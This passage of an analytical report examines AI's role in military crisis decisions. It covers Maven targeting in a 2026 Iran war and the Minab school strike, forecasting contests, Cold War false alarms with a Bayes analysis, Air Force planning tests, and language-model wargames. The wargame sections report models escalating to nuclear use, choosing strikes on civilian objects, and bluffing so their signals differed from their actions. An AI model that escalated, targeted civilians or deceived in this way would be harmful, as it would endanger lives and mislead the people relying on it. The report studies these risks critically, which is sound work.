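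The 2026 war with Iran was Maven's largest test. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. This is strong evidence that software can organise an attack quickly, but weak evidence about whether it can read a crisis, because the United States had already decided to fight. Its planners needed to know where Iran's forces were, whereas a prime minister in a crisis needs to know what the other government will do next.

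### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests come closer to testing that, since many of their questions concern what governments will do. In September 2026 an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes questions about the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winner alone in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, an amount a government could certainly afford.

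The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, so a comparison with selected professionals is more informative. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using a separate benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record.

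The best people still have a small edge over the best machines. In Wilson's comparison, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. Even a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A government that averaged whatever models it could buy might therefore do worse than one that chose a few good ones.

Machines forecast well partly because they can do more research than people. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's software read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks machines lack the feel for how events usually go that people get from experience, and that their judgement is generally worse. But he now believes such judgement matters less in forecasting than he once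 thought, because machines can look up how often similar events have happened where a person would have to guess. Machines are sometimes overconfident and miss connections, as people do. He also cautions that recent tournaments were more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

These results should change how a leader prepares for the six-hour decision about the battery. One company offers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, while a panel of superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. The prime minister should ask several machines whether the other side is likely to fire again, and compare their reasoning with her intelligence chief's. A ten-minute forecast would not help the captain, who has 160 seconds.

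However, good scores on ordinary questions are weak evidence of skill at predicting rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of war in a given month at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. Nearly every month passes without war, so both get almost perfect scores. It would take several hundred comparable cases to tell which forecaster was closer to the truth, yet a tenfold difference can determine whether a leader should believe an alarm. Contest questions also have clear answers and mostly concern events that nobody is trying to disguise. Finally, forecasting a rival's move is a different skill from choosing a response, and language models' behaviour in simulated crises is better evidence of how well they choose.

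### Few cases, deception and hidden intentions

Image-recognition software learns from millions of labelled pictures, but Brecher and Wilkenfeld's data set, which covers most of the twentieth century, contains only a few hundred international crises, very few of which had nuclear weapons on both sides. CSET warns that this shortage of data may limit AI's ability to predict the outcomes of combat, and that traditional intelligence work may be more valuable because it can draw on a richer understanding of the context. It also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which nobody has accurate models. Software can use a few seconds of radar data to calculate where a missile will land, but there is no similar equation for how a president will react to losing a coastal battery.

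Rivals also have good reason to make the signals misleading. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly moved troops towards the Suez Canal for exercises and then sent them back. When it massed them in October for a real attack, Israeli military intelligence judged that this was most likely another exercise. Software trained on the earlier movements could easily have made the same mistake, because they had all ended peacefully. At the reef, a decoy built to fly at the speed and height of an anti-ship missile will match the entry for that missile in the software's library.

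Intentions often leave no trace that a sensor can detect. A satellite can count the trucks leaving a missile base, but the count doesn't show whether the commander is dispersing missiles to launch an attack or to protect them from one. There may also be no intention to detect, because the rival's leader hasn't decided what to do. Intercepted conversations can help, but the speakers may be lying, and a cabinet meeting the next day may change their plans.

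Governments with much the same images can therefore disagree. In early 2022 the Western allies all knew that Russia had massed troops around Ukraine. American and British intelligence concluded that it would invade, but many French and German officials doubted it, partly because they thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm. Washington had secret sources that it did not fully share, so the allies' evidence differed. But much of the dispute was about what risks Vladimir Putin would accept, which more images of tanks could not have settled.

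### The Minab school strike

Even a record of a physical fact can be wrong if it is old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound.

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting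 database. The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command officers created the strike coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also said the cause was probably an intelligence error.

AI's part in the disaster is less well established than the stale data. According to the officials, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. The officials also said that some people at Central Command relied on the software too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding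 faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

No public evidence shows that an algorithm mistook the school for a base, or that software decided to attack it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* hold people responsible. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

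In another account, people ignored warnings, which is almost the reverse of overreliance. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that people had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The sources said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets displayed such alerts. If that platform was part of Maven, the software did flag stale intelligence and people overrode it. If it was separate, some staff may have ignored its alerts while others waited for Maven to produce its own. The investigation's report might settle this, but in October Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There was no sign of its release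 by early December.

People had also removed some of the human checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory. The demand for an overwhelming first day left everyone else less time to look closely.

Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That supports a modest case for machines, since software can compare thousands of sites with recent images, which staff rarely have time to do. But it can do so only if somebody connects the relevant records. Maven combined more than 150 kinds of input, yet the analyst's 2019 remarks never led to a correction in the database.

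### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

An outdated record can lead people to mistake a school for a military base, and a faulty warning system can show a nuclear attack that isn't happening. On 9 November 1979, screens at America's air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other command posts, including the Pentagon's, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Simulated attack data meant for a test had entered the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert within minutes.

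A failing computer chip worth less than a dollar caused the false alarm on 3 June 1980. The headquarters constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the connection, with zeros where the number of incoming missiles would go. The chip began replacing some zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers on the screens changed without any pattern and differed between command posts, and once again the sensors had detected nothing. The fault recurred three days later.

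Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that one of these alarms nearly reached the president, though historians disagree about which one. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling President Carter when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no attack.

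On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from a network of warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more, and rated its own reliability as high. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had over a thousand, and he distrusted a system that had only recently gone into service. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but any missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

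In the two American cases, people recognised the error mainly by comparing the alarm with independent sensors. Software can do this too, probably faster, so these cases are partly an argument for better machines. Petrov could not make that comparison in time. He relied on his belief about how the Americans would behave, and he could have been wrong, since they might conceivably have begun with a small salvo aimed at Soviet command posts. He said years later that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

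These cases also don't show that people are generally good at judging alarms. No one has launched a large nuclear attack on a country with a warning system, so nobody knows how often officers would dismiss a real alarm. Tensions were high in the month of Petrov's alarm because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September. A more frightened colleague might have taken the five reported missiles for the start of a larger attack.

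### How far to believe an alarm

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability in light of new evidence, makes the problem exact. It needs three figures. One is the prior, *p*, the chance of an attack in a given hour before any alarm. Another is the detection rate, *d*, the chance that the system raises an alarm if there is an attack. The last is the false alarm rate, *f*, the chance that it raises one in an hour without an attack. The probability that an alarm is right is then:

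*d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

If, for illustration, the prior were 1 in 100,000, the detection rate 99 per cent and the false alarm rate 0.1 per cent, then 100 million such hours would include 1,000 attacks, and the system would catch 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of all its alarms would be right. A leader who heard that the system was "99 per cent accurate" and concluded from an alarm that war was 99 per cent certain would be badly wrong.

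Improving detection hardly helps. Even a system that never missed an attack would still be right only about 1 per cent of the time it raised an alarm, because the false alarms would be just as numerous. Changing either of the other two figures makes a large difference:

| Chance of attack in the hour | False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1% |
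| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 99% |

Engineers might work for years to cut false alarms a hundredfold and raise the figure from 1 to 50 per cent. A leader who came to believe that the rival was 100 times more likely to attack would get the same result with the old equipment. This is because the odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by *d*/*f*, which here is 990. The earlier odds describe the rival and *d*/*f* describes the sensor, so a hundredfold error in either has the same effect.

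The illustrative priors are high for peacetime. A chance of 1 in 100,000 an hour adds up to about 8 per cent a year, and 1 in 1,000 an hour, which would suit an acute crisis, adds up to more than 2 per cent a day. So the same alarm should be much more convincing in a crisis than on a quiet day. But the false alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, because forces on alert move in unusual ways and tired crews make mistakes. If it does, a leader who raises the prior without also raising the estimated false alarm rate will trust the alarm too much.

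A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose both have the same illustrative figures and the prior chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. If both raise the alarm, the chance of an attack is about 91 per cent. If one raises it and the other, which ought to have detected the same missiles, stays silent, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. The American officers faced roughly this second situation in 1979 and 1980. The calculation fails if both sensors share a fault, as two displays fed by the same computer do. Combining hundreds of sources in one system is therefore less reassuring when many of them draw on the same database.

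Sensors can also miss real attacks. On 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait about 20 minutes after a loudspeaker had announced the all-clear. Radar had not detected the drone, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). More sensitive sensors would probably catch more drones but also produce more false alarms. That trade is sensible for a base, where an unnecessary trip to the bunker does little harm, but it would be terrible for a country that might answer a false alarm with nuclear weapons.

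Petrov's reasoning fits the same formula. Suppose the prior was 1 in 1,000, so that an alarm alone would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack. Suppose also that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms usually showed that few. Seeing only five missiles then lowers the chance of attack to about 1 per cent. Software could do this calculation instantly, but someone would first have to supply the "one in 100", which is a judgement about American strategy.

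Having a computer calculate the prior does not make it objective either. Around 1980 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model to score Soviet strength relative to American strength, which was always set at 100. Soviet officials thought their country was safe at 60 or above. A 1990 review for the American president, declassified in 2015, reported that the Soviet score had fallen to 45 by 1984. Meanwhile the KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack, such as lights on late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, who served in its London station while spying for Britain, said that he and his colleagues reported alarming signs they did not believe in, because their superiors in Moscow had asked for them.

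Today's forecasting software is far better than that and could give a frightened leader a record of how similar confrontations ended, to check against the leader's own estimate. It would be most useful before a crisis, when there is still time to ask why its figure differs from the intelligence chief's. But no contest has yet tested whether it can tell a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack from a 1 in 1,000 chance. With the illustrative sensor, an alarm is almost certainly false at the first probability and as likely as not to be true at the second. The political estimate of the rival therefore matters as much as the quality of the sensor, but so far there is much more evidence of what machines can do with the sensor.

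## How good are the responses that machines propose?

Machines can now draft military responses far faster than human staffs, and in a US Air Force test in 2025 the best program also made fewer errors. The test covered jobs such as planning an air strike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. A prime minister deciding whether to order the strike at all needs a different kind of proposal. Most of the evidence about proposals of that kind comes from games in which language models play national leaders. The models used force readily in these games, but the rules often rewarded them for it.

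### From a situation report to a ranked list

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose software that would automate all four steps of planning in military doctrine. It would first analyse the mission, turning the commander's aim and the reports on terrain, resources and enemy forces into a set of requirements. It would then develop several courses of action, analyse each in simulations against the enemy's likely moves, and select the most effective.

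Their system is only a design, but the Pentagon has commissioned something similar. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a project awarded in March 2025 to a group that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Thunderforge is meant to take in large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and test them in automated wargames. The American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe are due to get it first.

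At the reef, the theatre commander might want to silence the coastal battery within six hours without widening the war. Software would first turn the situation report into a list of objects, such as the battery, its radar and two launchers that may have moved. It would then use tables of ranges and success rates to match each object with the aircraft, missiles and jammers that could deal with it. Finally, it would combine these into plans with routes, fuel and timings, discard any plan that broke a limit it had been given, and rank the rest. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) describes an experiment in May 2026 that divided the work similarly. Programs from different companies identified the objects, matched capabilities to them and generated the plans, while government software passed data from one program to the next.

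An early mistake in this sequence undermines the later steps. Park and colleagues warn that plans based on a wrong prediction of the enemy's moves may fail. For example, if the object at 03:40 came from a submarine, even a flawless plan to bomb the battery would be useless.

In July 2025, a team in a wargame at the US Army War College asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources, and the players took half an hour to notice, according to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*.

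Errors in ranking are less obvious, because the order can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the software scores each plan as its chance of silencing the battery minus *w* times its chance of starting a wider war. A missile strike has a 90 per cent chance of silencing the battery and a 30 per cent chance of starting the war. Jamming the battery's radar has a 60 per cent chance of silencing it and a 10 per cent chance of starting the war.

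| Weight on a wider war (*w*) | Missile strike | Jamming | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

The strike ranks first if *w* is below 1.5, and jamming ranks first if *w* is between 1.5 and 6. Above 6, doing nothing is better than both, assuming it carries no risk of war. A *w* of 6 means that a wider war would be six times as bad as silencing the battery would be good, and most prime ministers would surely set *w* higher. But a program told to find ways of silencing the battery won't list doing nothing as an option. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that two companies' systems in the Air Force's 2025 experiments ranked each recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent. Somebody still has to turn that intent into numbers or instructions, and choosing a weight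 like *w* is a political judgement.

### The Air Force's tests against human staffs

The Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies had about two weeks to build planning tools, which then worked on the same problems as military staffs. In the first experiment, in June, the tools made decisions about seven times faster without making more mistakes.

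In the second, people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times as high. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general on the project who said that some of the machines' plans would not have worked. The faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so only an expert would catch them. The U.S. Department of War reported that the software was about as accurate as the people. Both accounts may be right, because human plans often fail too. The department added that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

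In the third experiment, in September 2025, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard, according to Henley's report for the Air Force, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). The organisers watched for hallucinations, in which a model makes something up, and saw none. In Kott and colleagues' earlier trial of CADET, the program only matched human staffs on quality, so this looks like progress.

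The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, whereas the 48 per cent figure is for the human participants as a whole, so a commander shouldn't expect 97 per cent from whichever tool the Pentagon buys. The published accounts also omit who graded the plans and whether the graders, like CADET's judges, were unaware of which ones came from machines.

The conditions were also hard for the human participants. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. They gave participants an hour and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets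 on missiles and jammers, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The winning company had reformatted this material beforehand so that its software could read it.

A real crisis would impose several of these conditions, even though they look unfair to the human staffs. The problem would probably be unfamiliar, the staff would be tired, and there would be more to read than anyone could remember. The tidy data is the condition least likely to recur, because intelligence reports would not arrive in a format that a contractor had spent days preparing.

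The experiment also tested only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan, generating courses of action. If each step independently succeeded 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrected the failures, only about 67 per cent of plans would get through all 13 steps intact. Human operators announced the effects of weather, such as a closed airfield or a delay, because the simulation could not fully include it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said in January 2026 that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. A lieutenant who took part told Henley that some of the output was "about 80% solutions", which she found a good foundation to build on.

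The May 2026 experiment tested several steps together. An air battle manager said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results also showed much faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way and he gave no figures for quality. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes another trial, reported in September, also without quality figures.

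Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, expects people and machines working together to outperform either alone. She told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that participants would have liked the tools the next day. Her expectation about teams is plausible, but the headline figures compare machines with people, not with teams of both.

In these tests, a plan is viable if it would work once ordered. For example, the aircraft have enough fuel and the jammer covers the right radar. The tests did not assess whether bombing anything was a good idea, which is the question the prime minister has to decide.

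### The first crisis simulations

Researchers began testing language models on crisis decisions in 2023 and 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, even when the game began without any conflict. GPT-4-Base was the worst. It was also the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage in which people score a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer.

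Unlike that study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) included human players. It gave 214 national security experts and OpenAI's models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models made fairly similar choices overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did.

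Drinkall looked at targets instead of escalation. He ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The expected civilian casualties from the models' choices also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 on his measure in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Developers have since replaced all the models in these three studies, so the scores are out of date. But the differences between models suggest that the choice of supplier can affect how much harm a planning tool's proposals would cause.

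### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a much more elaborate game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

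Every turn had three phases. A model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a signal, which declared what it intended to do, and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so Payne could measure bluffing. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. They saw a description of each action but not the number assigned to it: −95 for surrender, 0 for returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead won the game outright, and in games with a deadline, the side holding more territory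 at the deadline won.

The models bluffed in different ways. Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, which built trust. At the middle levels, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and it sometimes went further than it had signalled even at low levels. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals most often overall, at 75 per cent, and when they didn't match, it more often did less than it had threatened.

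GPT-5.2 so often failed to follow through on its threats that its opponents came to rely on it. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it signalled several tactical nuclear strikes and chose to launch them. Gemini, its opponent, had predicted a conventional attack because of the earlier pattern.

Nuclear weapons featured in almost every game:

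| Model | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Made a strategic nuclear threat or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | One game, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Two games, by accident |

These percentages are out of 14 for each model, because Payne counted both sides of a model's game against itself. They probably overstate deliberate nuclear use somewhat. The threshold for tactical use appears to include every action numbered 450 or above, and two of those are threats rather than attacks. Accidents may also have pushed some models over that threshold.

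The accident rule simulated technical failures and unauthorised acts. Whenever a model chose an action at or above nuclear signalling, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in another, and accidents turned both into all-out war. Payne describes these as choices in some footnotes, but makes clear in the main text that they were not. Only Gemini chose all-out war, which it did by turn 4 of a game in which both sides had been told that the other was about to strike.

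This distinction matters when judging GPT-5.2's choices, but it shouldn't reassure a government much, because real crises have accidents too. Under Payne's rule, a leader who issues a final nuclear warning accepts at least a 5 per cent chance of destroying both countries, whatever he or she intended.

GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently when games had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in all eight of those games, compared with 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline. Against the other models, it won six of eight games with a deadline and none of the four without one.

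Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at the tactical threshold. Even when losing badly, no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

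### How much the rules explain

The scoring helps explain the lack of concessions. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on lost more territory than if it had stood still. The models didn't see the scoring numbers, but they saw the results of earlier turns and could work out that the more aggressive side usually gained. Payne's game also gave no reward for a settlement. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and every game had a winner. In 1962, by contrast, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey, and both could regard the outcome as a success.

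The scoring also favoured nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities gained little territory unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon, so a player had a reason to use one to make its threats more effective. Payne included this rule to preserve the distinction between threatening nuclear war and fighting one, but it may have encouraged models to use nuclear weapons.

The written scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. One told each side that the first to strike would probably survive, that hesitation meant annihilation, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said that all options must be considered when the alternative was the destruction of the nation. A model that uses a nuclear weapon when given such text may be reckless, or it may be following what it interprets as instructions.

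A related problem makes it hard to attribute GPT-5.2's change of behaviour to deadlines. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split as lopsided as one in six against eight in eight would occur only about 3 times in 1,000. But the games with deadlines also had different stories. Those without deadlines concerned alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines concerned a race for minerals, a feared first strike, the survival of a regime and a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He could have done so by running each scenario both with and without a deadline.

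No people played Payne's game, so nobody knows how often a human leader would have used nuclear weapons under its rules. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of people with models suggests that people might have been more restrained, but it involved older models and a different crisis. The most useful addition to Payne's study would be to have a group of officials play the same scenarios with the same scoring. It would also be useful to repeat the study with current models, since developers have replaced all three that he used. He writes that some follow-up work is already under way.

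The rules can't explain why the models differed. In the scenario about alliances, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities within 16 turns. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained by its training on human feedback, and that a threat of certain defeat could overcome that restraint, but he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. A government would still do well to test a model on the kind of crisis it would advise on, since good behaviour in a calm scenario may not carry over.

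An exercise at the US Army War College avoids the scoring problem because nobody was playing to win territory. In the exercise, held on 1 July 2025, a class of Army strategists drafted American policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the class's final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The exercise involved only one class and an old model, and final drafts are often milder than first ones. But the model was advising people, which is how governments are much more likely to use it.

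### Ways to reduce escalation

How readily a model uses force depends partly on its settings. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera and colleagues' game from its peaceful starting point with one small model, Mistral-7B. They chose it as a hard case because its developer had done little to make it safe. They ran ten simulations for each change they tried. The game scores each action from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear attack.

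| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature cut to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh aims against unwanted enemy reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so it takes fewer unusual actions. This would reduce escalation only if escalation is the unusual choice. If a model's most likely response to an attack is to hit back harder, a low temperature might make it do so more consistently.

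The two prompts asked the model to write out its private thoughts before acting. Without any change, the countries took about six nuclear actions across the ten simulations. With the de-escalation prompt they took none, and the average score on the final day fell from 11.1 to 6.5, although the countries still became more hostile over the 14 days. Adding only a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by 8 per cent, so making the model reason about the danger worked much better than informing it.

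Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a careless prompt can make a model look more dangerous than it needs to be. But they tested one model in one calm scenario, with no attack to answer and no deadline, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's restraint made it an easy target, and it lost every game against another model. This suggests that a model can also advise a prime minister badly by always urging calm.

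It would be better for a staff to run the same situation through a model with and without the de-escalation prompt and compare the advice. If the recommendations were similar, the prime minister could be more confident that they reflected the situation. If they differed sharply, she would know that a sentence in the prompt was determining the answer, and could ask who wrote it.

### Letting machines list the options and people choose

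French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue that the best role for AI in command is to generate options. It would process information quickly, offer several courses of action, challenge assumptions and point out gaps in an officer's reasoning. A person would make the choice, so the decision would not rely on the machine's own preference.

One of French and Lindsay's examples is the killing of 24 unarmed civilians by US Marines in Haditha, Iraq, in 2005. Researchers who studied the incident found that the marines, who had just lost a comrade to a bomb, missed signs that a car was harmless, such as that it was riding too high to be full of explosives. French and Lindsay suggest software could report such a fact neutrally, without recommending what to do about it.

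The proposal suits what machines have done well so far. They work quickly, retain the whole briefing, and in the Air Force's tests the best of them checked fuel and timing more reliably than people did. The proposal also lets the person accountable for the decision judge how much the risk of a wider war should count. American officers describe their own plans in similar terms. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that he wants computers to help staffs present commanders with a "menu of decisions".

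The main weakness of having machines propose responses is that they may leave out the best one. Even a leader with perfect judgement can then pick only the best option listed, and the list may shape what he or she thinks is possible. French and Lindsay worry about a system that offers troops a single option. Offering more options isn't much better if they are all similar, such as three air strikes.

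Simply generating more responses does not help either. In the Air Force's second experiment, two companies' systems each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem. The software therefore has to cut the list to a handful, and the best response can be lost in that cut as easily as it can be missed in the first place. A model that ignored all eight concessions available to it, as Payne's did, might well leave them off a shortlist of three.

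Good options can also take time to emerge. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers mostly discussed air strikes. He announced a naval blockade six days later. If asked that first morning for ways to destroy the missiles, a program could have produced dozens of viable plans for air strikes in seconds.

Wilcox and Metcalf give a modern example from the exercise on the Chinese cyber-attack. The students' proposals never mentioned Taiwan, which their instructor thought an important omission, and Donovan did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI can't come up with something missing from its data and instructions. That is too much to conclude from one exercise with GPT-4o, especially since the students missed Taiwan too. A newer model might have mentioned Taiwan unprompted, and GPT-4o might have done so if asked what the proposals left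 out.

Human staffs leave out options too, so a machine's list should be compared with a human one. Using both should be better than using either alone, provided that people write theirs first. The War College had already begun discouraging its teams from turning to AI at the outset because of what it saw in earlier games. A government could also require every list to include one option of each broad kind: force, pressure, negotiation and waiting. At the reef, the cabinet has six hours and could easily spend the first writing its own list, but the captain has 160 seconds and will have to choose from whatever is on the screen.

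## What pushes leaders to delegate?

A captain with 160 seconds to choose from a list could let the software choose too, and lack of time is the usual argument for doing so. Governments have other reasons. They receive more reports than their staffs can read, and they worry that a rival will act faster or that an enemy will kill the people who give the orders. Some headquarters also have fewer people to do the work by hand. Several of these pressures justify handing over only the collection and interpretation of information, but people often cite them as reasons to hand over the choice.

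### Short warning times

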